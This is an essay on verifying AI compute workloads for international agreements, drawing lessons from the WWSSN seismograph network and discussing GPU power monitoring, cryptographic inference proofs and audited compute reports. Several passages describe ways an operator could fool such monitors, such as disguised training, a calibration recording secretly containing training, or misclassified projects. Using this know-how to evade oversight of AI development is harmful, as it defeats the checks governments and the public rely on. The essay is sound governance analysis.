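Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested power monitoring with a Rogowski coil, a loop that fits around a cable and senses the changing current inside it. Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current drawn by a graphics processor (GPU), the type of chip that runs most AI models. The detector was built using only examples of permitted work, which were inference and idling, and raised an alarm at anything different. It flagged at least 99.9 percent of the time windows that contained training, including training disguised in five ways. When training alternated with declared inference, the detector caught all 188 episodes, with a median delay of 3 seconds.

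It also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. One event is too few to establish a rate, but at that rate a data center with detectors on 100,000 chips would produce more than 11,000 false alarms an hour. Checkers would need to combine readings from many chips, or over longer periods, before accusing anyone. Kimpson released the code and results, so other researchers can work on this problem.

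### The first pilots

Amodo is building a pilot of the record-and-rerun method on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The startup Lucid Computing is running a testbed in a research cluster, with monitoring equipment attached to racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team, which tries to defeat the monitoring, has authority over the test plan and publishes its results even when they are negative.

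Lucid's arrangement should be useful to outsiders, since a company that sells monitoring has an obvious reason not to publicize its failures. According to Nexithon Technologies' *Lucid Computing's $13M Bet* (2026), Lucid has about fifteen employees, raised $13 million in November 2026, and sells evidence of where an AI model runs. Amodo's article shows that both firms' work is under way but gives no results from either pilot.

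Cryptographers are trying another approach. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes FlashProve, a system in which a provider commits to a particular model and then supplies a mathematical proof that each response came from it. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify limits on the pace of AI development, but the proofs alone don't show what the provider's other chips are doing.

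Much of the recent work is on verifying inference, which is easier than verifying training. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns against depending on inference verification alone. Checkers who can verify only inference can support a complete pause in training, but not an agreement that lets companies continue training below a limit.

IFP considers none of these technologies mature and estimates that barely 50 people in the world work on them. The cost of equipment is another obstacle. A single modern AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for testing tens of millions. A standard seismograph station in the 1960s, at an average of $155,000, would also have seemed expensive to a university, but the university usually did not have to pay the full amount.

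Cankaya's *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* describes a similar situation, based on a workshop of about 40 people in Berkeley, California, in early 2026. The participants thought the field lacked talent and funding, and found almost no one in China working on verification for a treaty. But they expected that small demonstrations using ordinary parts could represent a treaty system fairly well.

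AI verification could probably grow faster than seismology did. Vela Uniform had to pay to train many of its seismologists, but many people already have the skills that AI verification needs and work on other things. They include network engineers, cryptographers and people who build hardware for high-speed trading.

### Seven conditions

The history of the Worldwide Standardized Seismograph Network (WWSSN) suggests seven conditions that help outsiders check governments, though the network did not meet all of them.

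| Condition | WWSSN | AI monitoring in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A signal that crosses borders without consent | Seismic waves | Buildings and heat are visible from space, but not what the chips compute |
| A standard instrument | The same calibrated seismographs at about 120 stations | Several competing prototypes |
| Raw records open to all | Complete daily records at the cost of copying | Satellite images and some laboratory results, but no traffic records from commercial data centers |
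| A second scientific use | Research on earthquakes and the Earth's interior | Possible research on AI progress; other uses are mostly commercial |
| Known cases for calibration | Explosions with announced yields, but almost none at the main Soviet site until 1988 | Laboratory runs; few published figures for current models |
| A lasting funder | None after ARPA left in 1967 | Donors, investors and proposals for government money |
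| A forum for disputes | Journals and congressional hearings | Papers and workshops, but little official data to dispute |

The missing signal is the most serious difference, because money and agreement could eventually remove the others. The Soviet government could refuse to host a station, but it could not stop P waves from reaching one in Norway. Kimpson describes power draw as something checkers can measure without the operator's cooperation, but someone has to put a coil around the right cable. A meter on the line outside a data center would record the combined power draw of thousands of chips, and the experiment does not show that anyone could detect hidden training in that total.

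Trager (2025), in *Prioritizing Technical Governance Investments*, distinguishes developers who test a system they control from outside checkers, who have to rely on signals from whoever operates it. AI monitoring would leave outsiders dependent on the operator in this way, so it would be less like the WWSSN than like the American stations in Kazakhstan in 1987, which had to shut down for every Soviet test.

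A standard instrument looks more achievable. Participants at the Berkeley workshop mostly agreed on the outline of a system in which the operator declares its work and outsiders check it with add-on devices and a secure cluster. Engineers still have to choose parts, such as whether to use programmable network cards, which are easier to experiment with, or custom circuits, which are more secure. If the United States and China each adopted their own design, a dispute over hidden training could begin with a quarrel over the equipment, as the 1959 talks began with one over the Benioff seismograph.

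Verification could have a second use in commerce, where companies already have reasons to buy it. A customer may want proof that a provider has not substituted a cheaper model, or that a computation stayed in Europe. Selling such proof could support jobs for engineers whether or not governments sign a treaty, as oil exploration did for seismologists. But a customer wants evidence about its own work and has no reason to publish it. Earthquake researchers needed records from many countries to locate even one event, so their field depended on sharing. IFP argues that researchers working on AI safety and security would benefit if companies disclosed more about how they develop AI. Their work is closer to the role earthquake research played, although it requires figures on AI development more than records of network traffic.

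Kimpson's results show that the detector depends heavily on its calibration, which uses a recording of permitted work. When the recording left out idle time, the mistake was obvious because the detector was in alarm for 99.97 percent of later idle time. But if the operator secretly ran training during the recording, the detector could classify training as normal and miss it later, with no false alarms on declared work to reveal the problem. More measurements would not help, because each would have the same error. The American correction for the rock under Kazakhstan also put the same error into every measurement, but that error led toward false alarms rather than missed violations.

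ARPA dealt with this kind of problem by setting off explosions whose time, place and yield it knew. An AI testbed could do the same much more cheaply by running known jobs on known chips and publishing the recordings. Researchers would have to repeat this for new chips and software.

DARPA would be an odd choice for permanent funding, since its predecessor built the WWSSN and then left others to find the money to run it. IFP wants DARPA to build prototypes, the National Science Foundation to fund the underlying science, and a consortium of government, companies and donors to coordinate the work. It also wants Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing office, at least $84 million a year for all its work. These proposals don't settle who would maintain thousands of taps ten years later.

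Data center owners could pay for the monitoring. In their introduction to a podcast episode on Plan A, a proposed international agreement, Rodriguez and Cox cite the plan's estimate that verification equipment would add 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center. The first equipment would cost several billion dollars. This is a small expense for the industry, and funding from owners would be more reliable than grants, but the owners might then expect to control the records.

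A forum for checkers is easier to create than a supply of measurements for them to check. According to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), more than 100 researchers and engineers met on 17 May 2026 to discuss how third parties can produce trustworthy evidence about AI systems without unrestricted access to them. IFP proposes a competition in which teams would run small clusters under mock agreements and could win prizes by cheating without getting caught or by proving that another team had cheated. Such events can expose a bad method. Researchers already have journals in which to discuss a dispute over an actual data center, but they would have little to publish unless someone released the measurements.

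### Secrets, weak proxies and private owners

Daley gives a good reason why governments might never release AI monitoring records. He imagines an agreement in which the United States and China must declare any training run above a certain size in advance. AI companies and cloud providers would keep records that they could not alter without being noticed, and a secretariat run jointly by the two countries would receive the relevant ones.

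A rival may also learn something useful from a record good enough to reassure it. Daley draws on the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who argue that inspections can reveal weaknesses an adversary could exploit in a later crisis. Removing sensitive details would leave more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents could cite to demand more access. Better analysis doesn't solve the problem, because AI tools that find more violations would also extract more secrets.

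He is surely right about complete network traffic. A seismogram might reveal a bomb's yield, but a data center's traffic can contain customers' questions, a company's research methods and military work. The objection is weaker for records such as the number of chips, the total power or the length of a training run.

Daley's secretariat would also leave outsiders dependent on the two governments, which might sometimes both prefer to ignore a violation, perhaps to protect other negotiations. If the governments had agreed to ignore a large nuclear test, seismologists could have used their own data to expose the deal. Nobody outside the secretariat could use its records to expose a similar deal.

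Even complete records of computing might not show what checkers need to know. As Anthropic's statement about its 2026 models suggests, a limit on the size of training runs could miss very capable models. The distinction between inference and training is also of limited use. Dean and Larsen count internal coding agents and practice runs for reinforcement learning as inference. A company could truthfully declare that a data center was doing only inference while thousands of AI agents there designed its next model.

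Seismologists also relied on a proxy, measuring seismic magnitude to estimate an explosion's yield. But the relation between the two depended on rock, which stays the same for decades, while the relation between computation and capability changes whenever a company finds a better algorithm. Amodo's alternative claim, that the chips are running a specific model which has passed certain safety tests, avoids some of this problem, but its usefulness depends on how good the tests are.

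Another obstacle is who owns the data. The American government ran the center that copied the WWSSN's film, so it could decide to sell copies to anyone. Competing private companies run most leading AI data centers, and even the evaluators they admit have to accept some redactions. IFP opposes a legal duty to publish most technical figures, so its plan for openness depends on companies volunteering them.

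### What each reply leaves for outsiders

Supporters of verification have replies to these objections. To test those replies, suppose an official body announces that a data center has complied with a limit on training, and a university group doubts it.

Amodo's reply is to verify only narrow claims. This protects secrets well, but if the official body publishes only a verdict, the group has nothing to analyze. Cryptographic proofs could be an exception, because if a company published them in a form anyone could check, the group could verify the claim without trusting the official body. But the proof would cover only that claim, and the group would probably be suspicious of work the company had not declared.

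The official body could also publish the hashes soon after the taps record them. The group could not read the traffic from the hashes, but it could tell if someone later replaced the records. Copies of the WWSSN film in Britain and Japan gave similar protection. Outsiders could also use the film to find mistakes in the original interpretation, which they could not do with hashes alone.

Releasing records after a delay would give the group more to work with. WWSSN film was useful even though it arrived late. IFP estimates that Chinese and openly available models are about eight months behind the best American ones, so the size of a two-year-old training run would probably have little commercial value. A delay would do less to make customers' conversations or military work safe to publish. Old power recordings might still be safe to release, and if they were detailed enough, the group could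 run its own detector on them and contradict the official finding. By then the company might have replaced the model several times, so the group's work would mainly help correct the method and discourage false statements.

Companies could also publish totals instead of raw records. Dean and Larsen propose that companies report how they divide their compute every two weeks or so. In an example of a slowdown, research on more capable models falls to 20 percent, while 51 percent goes to serving customers. An independent auditor would check the underlying logs, and the report would include the estimated error and any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve. Dean and Larsen want legal penalties for false reports. They admit that their basic method could not withstand strong pressure to cheat, but think extra safeguards could limit the error to about 6 percent.

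The university group could compare the reported total with satellite evidence and might discover a data center missing from the report. But satellite images would not show whether the company had divided the total the way it reported.

The plan does include one useful clue. Each report would describe perhaps 30 projects that the company had classified as something other than capability research, chosen at random in proportion to their computing power. If 10 percent of the computing in that category were misclassified, the chance that the sample would include at least one such project is

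1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96 percent

But outsiders would read descriptions rather than code, and a carefully written description might hide a project's purpose. They could find a suspicious entry and ask about it, but they would usually have to rely on the auditor for proof.

Open testbeds would let outsiders challenge the official method. Suppose the university group repeated Kimpson's experiment with many kinds of training and found one that the official detector consistently missed. This would seriously weaken the finding of compliance, just as Long Shot had weakened the assumption that the Nevada formula worked everywhere. But the group could not show that the company had used that kind of training. Sykes could estimate the yields of Soviet tests because he had both a better formula and public measurements of those tests. A testbed can give outsiders a better detection method, but not measurements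 of the company's own training.

IFP would open the testbeds only to government, industry and nonprofit partners, whereas the WWSSN offered copies of its recordings to anyone who paid for them. The partners could let more people benefit by publishing their raw recordings along with their conclusions.

IFP also recommends building a pilot data center in which every part of the computing could be verified. Its operators could reserve some chips for work that contains no secrets, publish all the traffic and power recordings from those chips, and keep a sealed list of the jobs they ran. Outside groups could then try to identify the jobs and compare their answers with the official monitor's before the list was opened.
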